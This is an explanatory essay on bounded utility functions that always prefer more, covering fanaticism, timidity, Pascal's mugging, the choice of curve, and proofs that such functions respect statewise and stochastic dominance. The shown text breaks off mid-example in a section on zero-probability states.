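# Bounded utility functions that always prefer more: free improvements, risk and fanaticism

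## Utility, amounts and risk: the background

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires should affect its choices. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. In the standard version of the theory, an agent calculates each option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome the option might have by that outcome's probability, then adding the results. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

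A utility function is bounded above if no outcome's utility exceeds some fixed number. Philosophers and economists are interested in bounds because, without one, a tiny chance of a large enough prize outweighs any good that the agent could have had for certain. But a bound also seems to have an ugly implication, that someone close to it would have little or no reason to save another life or make another person happy. Whether this follows depends on what utilities measure, and they measure two things that are easy to confuse.

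### Ranking outcomes, and measuring the gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three rising numbers, assigned to Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in that order, can represent these preferences, such as 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 1,000. A utility function that represents only the order of preferences is ordinal.

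Ordinal utilities can't guide choices that involve risk, because their averages are meaningless. Suppose one coin flip yields a prize with ordinal utility 2 or 4, and another yields a prize with ordinal utility 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. But relabelling the top prize 10 instead of 5 leaves the ranking of the four prizes unchanged, and the averages become 3 and 5, so the second flip looks better.

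Averaging utilities makes sense only if the numbers measure the gaps between outcomes, and the standard way to measure those gaps is with a lottery. Suppose the traveller can choose either Bangkok for certain or a ticket that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. If p is close to 1 she takes the ticket, and if it is close to 0 she takes Bangkok. Somewhere in between, say at p = 3/4, she doesn't mind which she gets. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the ticket has an expected utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. Since she likes Bangkok exactly as much as the ticket, Bangkok also has utility 3/4, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

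The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. Once the two end points are chosen, her preferences determine every other value. A function of this kind is cardinal, and the size of a difference in utility is its cardinal weight, which determines how much risk the agent will accept to gain that difference.

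The method goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent has such a function whenever its preferences among lotteries meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). Any outcome ranked between two others is exactly as good as some mixture of those two (continuity). Mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two lotteries never reverses their order (independence).

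People dispute the last two axioms, continuity and independence. Continuity implies that a person who wants ten dollars should accept some small enough chance of death to get them. People take such a risk when they cross the street to pick up a dropped ten-dollar bill, though the implication can sound absurd when stated abstractly. Many people's choices violate independence in a case that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Most arguments in the debate about bounds rely on all four axioms.

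### The same ranking with a different attitude to risk

Replace the cities with amounts of some good, such as years of happy life or lives saved, and write x for the amount. The plainest utility function is linear, U(x) = x. Now squash it by taking the square root of every number. Nothing happens to the ranking of sure amounts, since the larger of two amounts also has the larger square root. What changes is the agent's willingness to gamble. Ask at what probability a chance of 400 units, with nothing otherwise, would be exactly as good as 100 units for certain. The answer is U(100) divided by U(400):

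| Utility function | U(100) | U(400) | Chance of 400 that matches a sure 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x squared | 10,000 | 160,000 | 1/16 |
| x | 100 | 400 | 1/4 |
| square root of x | 10 | 20 | 1/2 |

All three agents prefer more to less, so each would trade 100 units for 400 if the trade were free and carried no risk. They differ only in how large a chance of ending up with nothing they will accept in pursuit of the larger amount.

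On the usual account, being risk-averse about amounts means having a utility curve of the third kind, which rises by less with each further unit. Such a curve is called concave. An agent with a concave utility function would rather save 10 lives for certain than flip a coin between saving 9 and saving 11. A concave function can still be unbounded. The square root, for example, eventually passes every number, reaching 1,000 at a million units and a million at a trillion. For a function to be bounded, the contribution of each further unit has to shrink much faster than it does for the square root.

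### Fanaticism and timidity

A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The simplest prospects have the form "x with probability p, and otherwise nothing". Here "nothing" means the baseline, the outcome in which the agent gets no extra amount of the good. If U(0) = 0, the expected utility of such a prospect is p × U(x). *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) points out that the zero on a cardinal scale is arbitrary, so the baseline can be an outcome that already contains a great many happy lives.

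Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares Charity A, which saves one person for certain, with Charity B, which has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. B saves 10 lives on average, so an agent whose utility is linear in lives prefers it. Few people find that preference outrageous. But the same agent also prefers Charity Z to A, because Z has a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people, which is again 10 lives on average. An agent who chooses Z over A lets someone die and almost certainly helps no one.

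Fanaticism is the general form of that preference. For any finite payoff x, however good, and any probability p above zero, however small, there is some finite payoff y such that y with probability p is better than x for certain. (The name varies. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this recklessness, because other writers have used "fanaticism" for several related conditions, some of them about infinite payoffs.)

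Beckstead and Thomas show how a series of swaps that each look good can end badly. A dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, and the man accepts. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the man holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and he dies that night.

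He could have stopped after ten swaps, with a probability just over 0.99 of getting ten billion years. But wherever he stopped, he would be turning down ten times as much to avoid slightly more risk. Timidity is the willingness to do that no matter how much is on offer. More precisely, preferences are timid if, however strictly one reads "tiny", there is a payoff x and probabilities p and q, with q smaller than p by only a tiny amount, such that x with probability p is no worse than any finite payoff, however large, with probability q.

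The argument does not depend on the devil's particular numbers. If an agent is never timid, some larger payoff always makes up for a small enough cut in probability. A chain of such cuts can make the probability as small as we like, and if "better than" is transitive, the last prospect in the chain is better than the first, which is fanaticism. A theory can therefore avoid both timidity and fanaticism only if it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find both timidity and fanaticism hard to believe for many kinds of goods, and they aren't inclined to give up transitivity either.

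For an agent that maximises expected utility, this choice is the same as the choice between an unbounded utility function and a bounded one. If utility has no upper limit, then for any sure payoff x and any positive probability p, there is a payoff y whose utility is greater than U(x)/p. Then p × U(y) is greater than U(x), so the agent gives up x for a probability p of getting y. If p is one in a trillion, y needs more than a trillion times the utility of x. If instead no utility exceeds some limit M, then for any payoff x with positive utility, the agent prefers x to every gamble whose probability of success is below U(x)/M, whatever the prize, because p × U(y) is at most p × M, which is less than U(x). This agent is not fanatical, and since its preferences are transitive, it has to be timid.

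### Utility, value and well-being

Thinking that the world can only get so good is one way to have a bounded utility function, but there are others.

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Value is how good an outcome is overall. Utility, in the decision-theoretic sense, is the quantity an agent averages when comparing prospects. Suppose that no single life can hold more than 100 units of well-being. Under totalism, the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it, so a world with N lives at that maximum has a value of 100 × N. Value is therefore unbounded even though the well-being in each life is bounded. An agent can still have bounded utility by applying a bounded function to total value. As Wilkinson notes, arbitrarily large amounts of additional value may then add arbitrarily little utility, even though each addition makes the outcome better. Beckstead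 and Thomas describe this attitude as "pure" risk aversion, meaning caution about value itself and not just about lives or years.

Not everyone accepts that utility and value can differ. The philosopher John Broome holds that the question "how much better?" is at best ambiguous until one looks at choices under risk, and that expected value theory in effect defines the answer. On his view a limit on utility would be a limit on value, and nobody could say that value grows without end while declining to gamble on it. The disagreement matters because a limit on utility is a claim about how much risk a sensible agent takes for the sake of more, whereas a limit on value is a claim about how good things can be, and the two claims need different defences. For some goods a limit on value is strange, because helping n people by a given amount seems n times as good as helping one, however large n is.

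### Pascal's mugging

The best-known story about unbounded utility comes from a blog post, Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The stranger's number has four arrows and is far larger still.

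Nobody should believe the threat, but Yudkowsky points out that it is negligible only if its probability is extremely small. Solomonoff induction, a well-known formal account of reasoning from evidence, gives a hypothesis a starting probability that halves with each extra binary digit in the shortest program that generates it. A short program can describe an enormous number, so the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

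Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story with a promise in place of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to return tomorrow with ten times its contents. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in a thousand that a man like this keeps his word. The mugger raises the offer to two thousand times, but Pascal reasonably replies that the man is far less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite number of happy days, and he promises Pascal 10¹⁸ of them. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger both has such powers and will use them as promised at 10⁻¹⁶. The expected gain is therefore 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, while the wallet is worth only one to him. Pascal, who has said that his utility is unbounded and that twice as many days are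 always twice as good, can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Larger numbers make the trouble plainer. Let the promise be 10³⁰ units and the probability 10⁻²⁰. With linear utility the expected gain is

10³⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10¹⁰,

or ten billion units. If a unit is a happy day, the agent should give up anything short of 27 million years of certain happiness for this one chance. No ordinary cost comes near that. Nor does a merely concave function help for long. Under the square root, a promise of 10³⁰ has a utility of only 10¹⁵, and the expected gain falls to 10⁻⁵, so the agent keeps its wallet. The mugger then promises 10⁶⁰, and the expected gain is ten billion again.

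One can dispute the probabilities instead. Pascal's first reply, that bigger promises are less credible, would protect a linear agent if the probability fell at least in proportion to the promise, however large the promise. Yudkowsky's point about short descriptions is a reason to doubt that it does. Several readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that refusing the stranger might just as easily cause the catastrophe as prevent it, so the two possibilities cancel. For a linear agent, they would have to cancel almost perfectly. If paying brings the 10³⁰ units with a probability of 1.01 × 10⁻²⁰, and refusing brings them with a probability of 1.00 × 10⁻²⁰, paying is still better by 10⁸ units in expectation. Objections based on the paradoxes of infinity don't apply either, since every quantity in the story is finite.

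An upper limit on utility blocks the mugger's argument, because past some point a larger promise adds almost no utility and so can't make up for its tiny probability. But the mugger's victim was right that two thousand happy days are better than one thousand. Does the limit also make the agent indifferent to further good?

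## Choosing a curve that always rises but stays below a limit

Whether a bounded utility function always assigns more utility to larger amounts depends on how its curve approaches the limit. The curve can reach the limit at some amount and stay flat after that, or it can keep rising towards the limit without reaching it. Both kinds of function are bounded above, but people who object to bounds often have only the flat kind in mind.

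An exchange on the discussion forum LessWrong shows the confusion and its cure. It took place in the comments under *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a post about how far to trust estimates that a charity does an enormous amount of good. One reader had written that bounded utility functions work fine, without any mathematical difficulties. Another objected that killing 3↑↑↑↑↑↑3 people shouldn't be OK just because 3↑↑↑3 people are left and "my happiness meter is maxed out anyway". A reply pointed out that this objection assumes one particular function, which rises with the amount x up to some threshold S and then stops:

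U(x) = x if x is below S, and U(x) = S otherwise.

This is a hard cap, and an agent with a hard cap is indeed indifferent to free improvements beyond S. But the person replying added that it is easy to write down a bounded function that always assigns more utility to a larger finite amount than to a smaller one: "You never 'max out,' just become willing to take smaller risks for incremental gains." The objector, who had thought of a bounded function as one with a cutoff, asked for an example and conceded the point after getting one.

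If S is 1,000 lives, an agent that has saved 5,000 people doesn't mind losing 4,000 of them. Its attitude to risk is also odd, because it changes abruptly at the cap. With 500 lives secure, the agent will stake them all on a 51% chance of saving 1,000, but with 1,000 secure, it won't stake them on a 99.9999% chance of saving a billion. These preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which allow indifference between any two outcomes, but indifference to 4,000 deaths is still a bad preference.

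The cap is also one of the oldest bounded functions. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described what is now called the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. In one common version, the prize is one coin if heads comes on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half a coin to the average prize (1/2 × 1, then 1/4 × 2, then 1/8 × 4), so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. In a 1728 letter, the mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed treating every sum above 2²⁴ coins, about 16.8 million, as no better than 2²⁴. The first 24 possible lengths then add 12 coins to the average and all longer games together add one, so the game is worth 13 coins.

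Cramer saw that this was wrong, because a hundred million coins do give more pleasure than ten million, though not ten times as much. So he also tried the square root, which never stops rising and brings the fair price below three coins. But the square root has no upper limit, and if the prizes quadruple at each toss instead of doubling, the average is infinite again. Karl Menger later showed that some such game exists for every unbounded function. Each of Cramer's proposals therefore had only one of the two properties sought in the LessWrong reply.

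### Steps that add up to a finite total

Suppose the good comes in whole units. Write a₁ for the utility that the first unit adds, a₂ for the utility that the second adds, and so on. If U(0) = 0, the utility of N units is the sum of the first N steps:

U(N) = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N.

The function is strictly increasing if every step is greater than zero. When the steps are positive, it is also bounded above if their sum converges, meaning that the total stays below some finite number however many steps one adds. A function that always rises but stays below a limit must meet both conditions. The hard cap fails the first because every step past S is zero, and the linear function fails the second because every step is 1.

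Infinitely many positive steps can have a finite total. Someone who repeatedly walks half the remaining distance to a wall takes steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the original distance. Every step brings them closer to the wall, but no number of steps takes them past it.

The steps must shrink for the curve to stay below a limit, but shrinking is not enough. Suppose the nth unit adds 1/n, so the hundredth unit adds a hundredth as much as the first. The third and fourth units together add 1/3 + 1/4, which is more than 1/2. The next four add at least 1/2, since each adds at least 1/8, and the next eight also add at least 1/2, since each adds at least 1/16. Each doubling of the number of units adds at least another 1/2, so the total eventually passes any limit.

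Now let the nth unit add 1/(n(n+1)) instead. The steps are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Each is a difference between two neighbouring fractions:

1/(n(n+1)) = 1/n − 1/(n+1).

When one adds them up, the −1/2 from the first step cancels the +1/2 from the second, the −1/3 from the second cancels the +1/3 from the third, and so on down the line. Only the first and last fractions survive:

U(N) = 1 − 1/(N+1) = N/(N+1).

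This is always less than 1, and it is always larger for N+1 units than for N.

| Units N | Total with steps 1/n | Total with steps 1/(n(n+1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 0.9990 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 0.9999990 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 21.30 | 0.9999999990 |

The function in the middle column is unbounded, but it rises so slowly that it takes about 1.5 × 10⁴³ units to reach a utility of 100. An agent with this function is still a fanatic. It will give up a sure 10 units for a one-in-a-hundred chance of a prize whose utility is above 293. A prize of roughly 10¹²⁷ units is large enough, and the mugger can easily promise one.

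Diminishing returns alone don't give a bound, even when the gains from each extra unit shrink faster than the square root's. The natural logarithm, whose gains are close to 1/n, has no limit. Requiring slower growth than the logarithm's doesn't guarantee a limit either. The logarithm of the logarithm reaches 10 only at about 10⁹⁵⁶⁶ units, but it also eventually exceeds any number.

A person therefore can't tell whether their utility is bounded just by noticing that further improvements matter less. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, another LessWrong post, relies on this kind of introspection. Its author tries to picture an ideal world and finds that each change seems to bring it closer to an optimum. The post argues that if the author's utility were unbounded, imagined improvements would keep yielding similar returns, as they would for someone who cared only about the number of paper clips. That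 is true of a linear function, but logarithmic utility is also unbounded, and someone who had it would notice shrinking returns too.

The difference between a bounded and an unbounded utility function can be too small to notice. If the nth unit of a good adds 1/n to utility, the total grows without limit. If it adds 1/n^1.01, the total approaches a limit of about 100.6. After a million units the two totals are 14.4 and 13.5. A person with the first function is fanatical and a person with the second is timid, yet they would make nearly the same choices over any amounts they have experience of. Introspection may be good evidence that utility is concave, but whether it has a limit depends on what one would say about prizes far outside anyone's experience.

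### A formula that goes wrong near zero

The example that the objector received was U(x) = 1 − 1/x², with U(0) = 0. For large amounts it does what the reply claimed. As x grows, 1/x² shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so utility climbs towards 1, and going from 3↑↑↑3 units to one more unit still raises it very slightly. At the other end the formula breaks down:

| Amount x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
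|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(x) | 0 | −99 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.889 | 0.99 |

This function gives one unit the same utility as none. If the units are lives, the agent doesn't care whether the first person lives or dies, yet the second person accounts for three quarters of all possible utility. The function is bounded above but not strictly increasing, and it fails to rise at the first life, which most people would think matters most.

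The problem is worse for fractions of a unit, and many goods come in fractions. If x counts years of happy life, half a year has a utility of −3, so the agent would prefer no extra life to six happy months. The agent would also choose nothing over a coin flip between half a year and a billion years, although both outcomes are better than nothing, because the flip's expected utility is at most 1/2 × (−3) + 1/2 × 1 = −1.

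These are defects of one formula, probably typed in haste, and they leave the reply's argument standing. Putting x + 1 in place of x is enough to cure them. The function 1 − 1/(x+1)² starts at 0, gives the first unit 0.75, and rises from there. But a simpler function has the same virtues, and it also has an adjustable scale:

U(x) = x/(x + k),

where k is some positive amount of the good. With k = 1 it gives N/(N+1) at whole numbers, which is the total in the right-hand column above.

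It is easy to check. U(0) = 0/k = 0. One can rewrite the function as 1 − k/(x+k), and since k/(x+k) is always positive, utility is always below 1. Since that fraction gets as close to zero as one likes when x is large enough, the limit is exactly 1. And for any two amounts x and y, with y the larger,

U(y) − U(x) = k(y − x) / ((x + k)(y + k)),

which is positive because everything in it is positive. That holds for fractions of a unit as well as whole ones, and for 3↑↑↑3 as well as for 3.

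The scale constant k is the amount at which utility reaches half its limit, since k/(k + k) = 1/2. If k is 1,000 lives, then 1,000 lives have a utility of 0.5, 9,000 have 0.9, 99,000 have 0.99 and 999,000 have 0.999. Each additional nine in the utility requires about ten times as many lives.

The objector's worry changes with this function. Let k be ten billion, and suppose someone proposes reducing a population of 10³⁰ to 10²⁰. Utility would fall from 1 − 10⁻²⁰ to about 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, so the agent would never agree for nothing. It would agree, though, to avoid a chance of slightly more than one in ten billion that everyone dies. The objector can still complain about the size of that trade, and a later comment in the thread made this complaint using a case about ten lives.

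*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* treats "bounded" as another way to say that a utility function has a maximum and a minimum value. The hard cap has a maximum, S, but the running function only approaches its limit of 1, because no amount of the good has a utility of 1. This difference can matter, for example when an agent may name any finite number of happy lives and will get exactly that many. An agent with the hard cap can do no better than to name S. An agent with the running function has no best answer, because a larger number would always be better, but it can get as close to the limit as it likes. If it names a billion times k, no larger number would raise its utility by as much as a billionth. If its utility were unbounded, then whatever number it named, some larger number would raise its utility by more than any given amount.

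### How quickly the curve flattens

Many other functions start at 0, always rise and have a limit of 1. Two common ones are the exponential, 1 − exp(−x/k), and the arctangent, (2/π) × arctan(x/k). The factor 2/π changes the arctangent's limit from π/2 to 1 without affecting any choice. Like the running function, both curves are almost straight near zero, so the agent treats small amounts roughly as a linear agent would. The arctangent is the straightest of the three. Doubling the amount from k/10 to k/5 multiplies its utility by 1.98, compared with 1.90 for the exponential and 1.83 for the running function.

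They differ much more at the other end. Here is the distance left to the limit, 1 − U(x):

| Amount x | x/(x+k) | Arctangent | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 10k | 0.091 | 0.063 | 0.000045 |
| 100k | 0.0099 | 0.0064 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1,000k | 0.0010 | 0.00064 | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |

For the first two functions, multiplying x by ten reduces the distance to the limit to roughly a tenth of what it was. The exponential divides that distance by about 2.7 every time x grows by k.

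Since the limit is 1, an agent that is sure of x refuses every gamble whose probability of success is at or below the table's value for U(x), whatever the prize. The distance 1 − U(x) is therefore a ceiling on the risk of losing everything that the agent will accept. At 100k, an agent with the running function will accept a risk of just under 1% if the prize is big enough. An agent with the exponential won't accept one chance in 10⁴³ of losing everything, even to multiply what it has by a trillion. Although this agent always prefers more, its choices are hard to distinguish from those of an agent with a cap. A computer may be unable to distinguish them at all, because standard double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − exp(−x/k) to exactly 1 once x passes about 38k.

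The choice of curve also affects what happens when the agent already has a lot that isn't at stake. Suppose it is sure of an amount b whatever it does. With the running function, a further x adds

U(b + x) − U(b) = k/(b + k) × x/(x + k + b).

The first factor is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which one has the highest expected utility. The second is the running function with k + b in place of k. An agent with a secure b therefore chooses among further gains as if its scale constant were larger by b, which makes it more willing to take risks. With the exponential, a secure b multiplies the utility of every further gain by exp(−b/k), so the agent chooses exactly as it would if it had nothing.

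Let k be 1,000 lives, and offer each agent a choice between saving 600 people for certain and a coin flip that saves 2,000 or none. If no other lives are counted, both agents take the sure 600. Its expected utility is 0.375 against 0.333 for the flip with the running function, and 0.451 against 0.432 with the exponential. Now suppose that 9,000 other people are safe in any case. The agent with the running function now takes the flip, whose expected utility is 0.9083 against 0.9057 for the sure 600, while the agent with the exponential still refuses it. Someone who thinks that having many people already safe should make an agent more willing to gamble on saving others has a reason to prefer the running function, while someone who thinks the 9,000 are irrelevant has a reason to prefer the exponential.

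A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* made a later version of the "maxed out" complaint, arguing that an agent approaching its maximum must care less and less about each new thing until it is "jaded beyond all caring", which the commenter called "utility death". Each new gain does add less utility, but when the value of every option shrinks by the same factor, the agent discriminates between them as well as before. In the example, with nothing secure, saving 2,000 people counts 1.8 times as much as saving 600. With 9,000 secure, it counts 2.9 times as much, which is closer to the ratio of the numbers themselves, 3.3. The agent does become less willing to risk the 9,000.

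The commenter's objection is stronger if the agent also cares about something whose value doesn't shrink. Suppose its utility is the sum of the running function and a separate term for its own comfort. After 9,000 lives, one more life adds about a hundredth of what the first life added, or about an eight-thousandth with the exponential, while an afternoon of rest adds as much as before. Such an agent would still save another person if that took no effort, but it would eventually stop making an effort to do so. The LessWrong reply had already addressed this by suggesting extra terms, such as one for the share of the achievable good that the agent has brought about.

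## Checking that free improvements are accepted

The running function increases with the guaranteed amount, so an agent that uses it accepts any certain, free addition. But most additions are uncertain, and the agent then compares options by their average utility. A short proof shows that a free improvement always raises this average.

### From a sure unit to a chance of one

Suppose the agent has x units for certain and can have one more. By the formula for the difference between two amounts, the extra unit adds

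U(x + 1) − U(x) = k / ((x + k)(x + k + 1)),

which is positive. If k is 1,000 lives and 9,000 people are already safe, saving one more adds about 0.00001.

Now suppose the extra unit arrives only in one state of the world, which has probability p. (A state settles everything the agent is unsure about, such as how a coin lands.) The other states contribute as much to expected utility as before, so the total rises by

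p × (U(x + 1) − U(x)).

This is a product of two positive numbers, so it is positive too. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a 9,001st person adds about 10⁻¹¹.

Finally, suppose the improvement changes the amounts in any number of states. The change in expected utility is then the sum, over all states, of each state's probability times the rise in utility there. No term is negative, because a free improvement makes no state worse, and at least one term is positive. So the sum is positive, and the agent accepts.

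This result is a version of the principle of statewise dominance, which Kosonen (2022) states in two parts in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. If one prospect turns out at least as well as another in every state, it is at least as good. If it also turns out better in some possible state, it is strictly better. An agent with the running function satisfies both parts as long as the amounts are finite and the state with the better outcome has a probability above zero.

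The proof also works for a linear agent if the expected utilities are finite. The bound guarantees that they are, even when there are infinitely many states. Beckstead and Thomas discuss the "Petrograd" game, which always pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game. If the St. Petersburg prizes are 1, 2, 4 coins and so on, and k is one coin, the running function gives the St. Petersburg game an expected utility of 0.632 and Petrograd 0.741, so the agent prefers Petrograd. For a linear agent, both expected utilities are infinite, so comparing them doesn't rank Petrograd higher.

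### Better odds without a better outcome in every state

Some prospects are plainly better than others even though they are worse in some states. Suppose a coin flip decides how many people each of two rescue plans will save. Plan A saves 3,000 on heads and 1,000 on tails. Plan B saves 1,000 on heads and 2,000 on tails. A doesn't dominate B statewise, because B does better on tails. But both plans are certain to save at least 1,000 people, both have an even chance of saving at least 2,000, and only A can save 3,000. A is at least as likely as B to save at least any given number of people, and for some numbers it is more likely. Economists then say that A stochastically dominates B.

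An agent with a strictly increasing bounded function always prefers the dominating prospect. When the good comes in whole units and U(0) = 0, this follows from the steps a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on that the successive units add to utility. The agent gets the nth step exactly when it gets at least n units, so a prospect's expected utility is

a₁ × P(at least 1) + a₂ × P(at least 2) + a₃ × P(at least 3) + …

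If A's probabilities are never lower than B's and sometimes higher, and every step is positive, A has the larger sum. The sum is always finite because the steps add up to no more than the limit.

According to the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024), one lottery dominates another exactly when every expected-utility maximiser who prefers more to less ranks the first at least as high as the second. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) gives the strict version, for strictly increasing utility functions. So agents with the linear, square-root and running functions agree about uncertain free improvements as well as sure ones.

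This makes a utility function easy to test, because we don't have to try it on gambles. A bounded function passes for every gamble over finite amounts if it gives the larger of any two finite amounts the higher utility. If it doesn't do so for some pair, a sure swap of the smaller amount for the larger is a free improvement that the agent doesn't prefer. For example, the function 1 − 1/x², with U(0) = 0, fails because it gives both 0 and 1 a utility of 0.

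A hard cap fails for every pair above its threshold. The table compares a cap at 1,000 lives with the running function, with k again at 1,000:

| Change | Running function | Hard cap |
|---|---|---|
| A sure 5,000 becomes a sure 6,000 | 0.833 to 0.857 | 1,000 to 1,000 |
| An even chance of 5,000 or 200 becomes one of 6,000 or 200 | 0.500 to 0.512 | 600 to 600 |
| Plan A replaces plan B | 0.583 to 0.625 | 1,000 to 1,000 |

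The agent with the cap never strictly prefers the worse option, so it satisfies the first part of statewise dominance and fails only the second. One might try to fix this by adding a rule to choose the dominating prospect when expected utilities tie. The agent would then accept every free improvement.

But the extra rule doesn't help when one prospect almost dominates another. Suppose a plan saves 5,000 people, except in a one-in-a-billion state where it saves 500. A second plan saves a million people, except in the same unlikely state, where it saves 499. The second plan doesn't dominate the first, and the agent with the cap counts only the one life that it might lose, so it chooses the first plan with or without the extra rule. Beckstead and Thomas make the same objection to a tie-breaking rule for a different theory, which ignores outcomes with small probabilities. An agent with the running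 function gains about 0.17 by switching to the second plan and loses less than 10⁻¹², so it switches. But if the first plan already saved more than about 2 × 10¹⁵ people in the ordinary states, this agent would also refuse to switch, no matter how many more the second plan saved.

### Improvements that cost a little

An agent that also cares about its own comfort may refuse even improvements that would barely reduce that comfort. Suppose each further rescue involves a loss of comfort that lowers its utility by 10⁻⁶, about a thousandth of the value of the first life.

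The most that any addition to x could bring is the distance left to the limit, k/(x + k). With k at 1,000 lives, this distance falls to 10⁻⁶ when x + k is a billion. So once x passes about 10⁹, no finite number of further lives is worth the cost. Below that point, the rescue has to save more and more people to be worth making:

| Lives already safe | Further lives that repay a cost of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
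| 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1,003 |
| 100 million | 11 million |
| 900 million | 8.1 billion |
| 1 billion | no finite number |

Beckstead and Thomas compare two prospects. The first offers 10¹⁰ years of happy life if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. The second offers 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years, and the agent chooses the first prospect. Kosonen gives a version with many people, in which the chance of a vast number of additional happy lives can't make up for an equal chance of one more headache. Neither case violates dominance, because the prospect with the larger prize is slightly worse on tails.

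How soon this happens depends on k. Suppose a second of misery takes away as much utility as the first second of happy life adds. If k is 10 years, the extra second of misery takes away about three times as much utility as the additional years could ever add, so the agent refuses them. If k is 1,000 years, the agent accepts, and it would refuse only if the first prospect already contained more than about 3 × 10¹³ happy years. A larger k raises this threshold, but a threshold exists for every k.

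One could argue that the preference for free improvements makes no practical difference, because every real act takes some time, money or attention. An agent that has already secured a billion lives would hardly ever meet a strictly free improvement, so it would act much as if additional lives had stopped adding utility.

This is partly right, but an agent often has to choose between options that cost the same. Suppose a health ministry has already secured a billion lives and committed its budget, and must now pick one of two vaccines with the same price. The first would save 10,000 more people, which adds 10⁻¹¹ to utility, and the second would save 20,000, which adds 2 × 10⁻¹¹. An agent with the running function picks the second, whereas an agent with a cap has no reason to prefer either. But if the second vaccine cost more, and the difference were worth more than 10⁻¹¹ of utility, the agent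 with the running function would pick the first. Its preference for saving more people therefore rarely affects the choice unless the prices are equal or nearly equal.

The objection also assumes that the agent gives up a different good from the one it gains. If a rescue is certain to save two lives and lose one, one more person survives overall, so the agent accepts it no matter how many people are already safe.

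A bet that could lose some of the same good can also be a free improvement. Pomatto and colleagues consider a coin flip that wins $12 or loses $10. It isn't a free improvement for someone whose wealth is certain, since tails leaves them poorer. But most people's wealth also depends on other risks, such as unemployment or house prices. If these risks are independent of the coin and have a suitable distribution, taking the bet raises the chance of ending up above some levels of wealth and lowers it for none. Every agent with a strictly increasing utility function then takes the bet, even if that function is bounded. In the paper's example, the background risk has a standard deviation of $3,525 and mostly follows a bell curve, with a small share of more extreme outcomes.

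Their theorem shows that, for any two gambles with different finite averages, some independent background risk makes the one with the higher average dominate the other. However, the background risk may have to be extremely spread out, and Kosonen cites work by Christian Tarsney showing that dominance arises much less readily for tiny probabilities of huge payoffs. A bounded agent can therefore refuse Pascal's mugger in most circumstances without violating stochastic dominance.

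### States with probability zero

The proof that a chance of an extra unit raises expected utility multiplied the gain by p. If p is zero, the product is zero, but a state with probability zero can still be possible. A fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time, although the probability of that is zero.

Kosonen discusses an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek. One prospect sends the agent to heaven if every coin toss lands heads, and another sends the agent to hell in the same case. Otherwise, nothing happens under either prospect. The first prospect is better in one possible state and equal in all the others, but the two have the same expected utility. This problem arises for every utility function with finite values, whether or not the function is bounded.

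Hájek proposes using dominance to break the tie. Following Kenny Easwaran, he argues that equal expected utilities don't require indifference, because the theory simply leaves the choice open. Kosonen shows that this conflicts with the continuity axiom. She takes three prospects, with utility equal to the sum of money:

- A pays $10 if every toss lands heads, and otherwise nothing.
- B pays $1 if every toss lands heads, and otherwise nothing.
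- C is a sure loss of $10.

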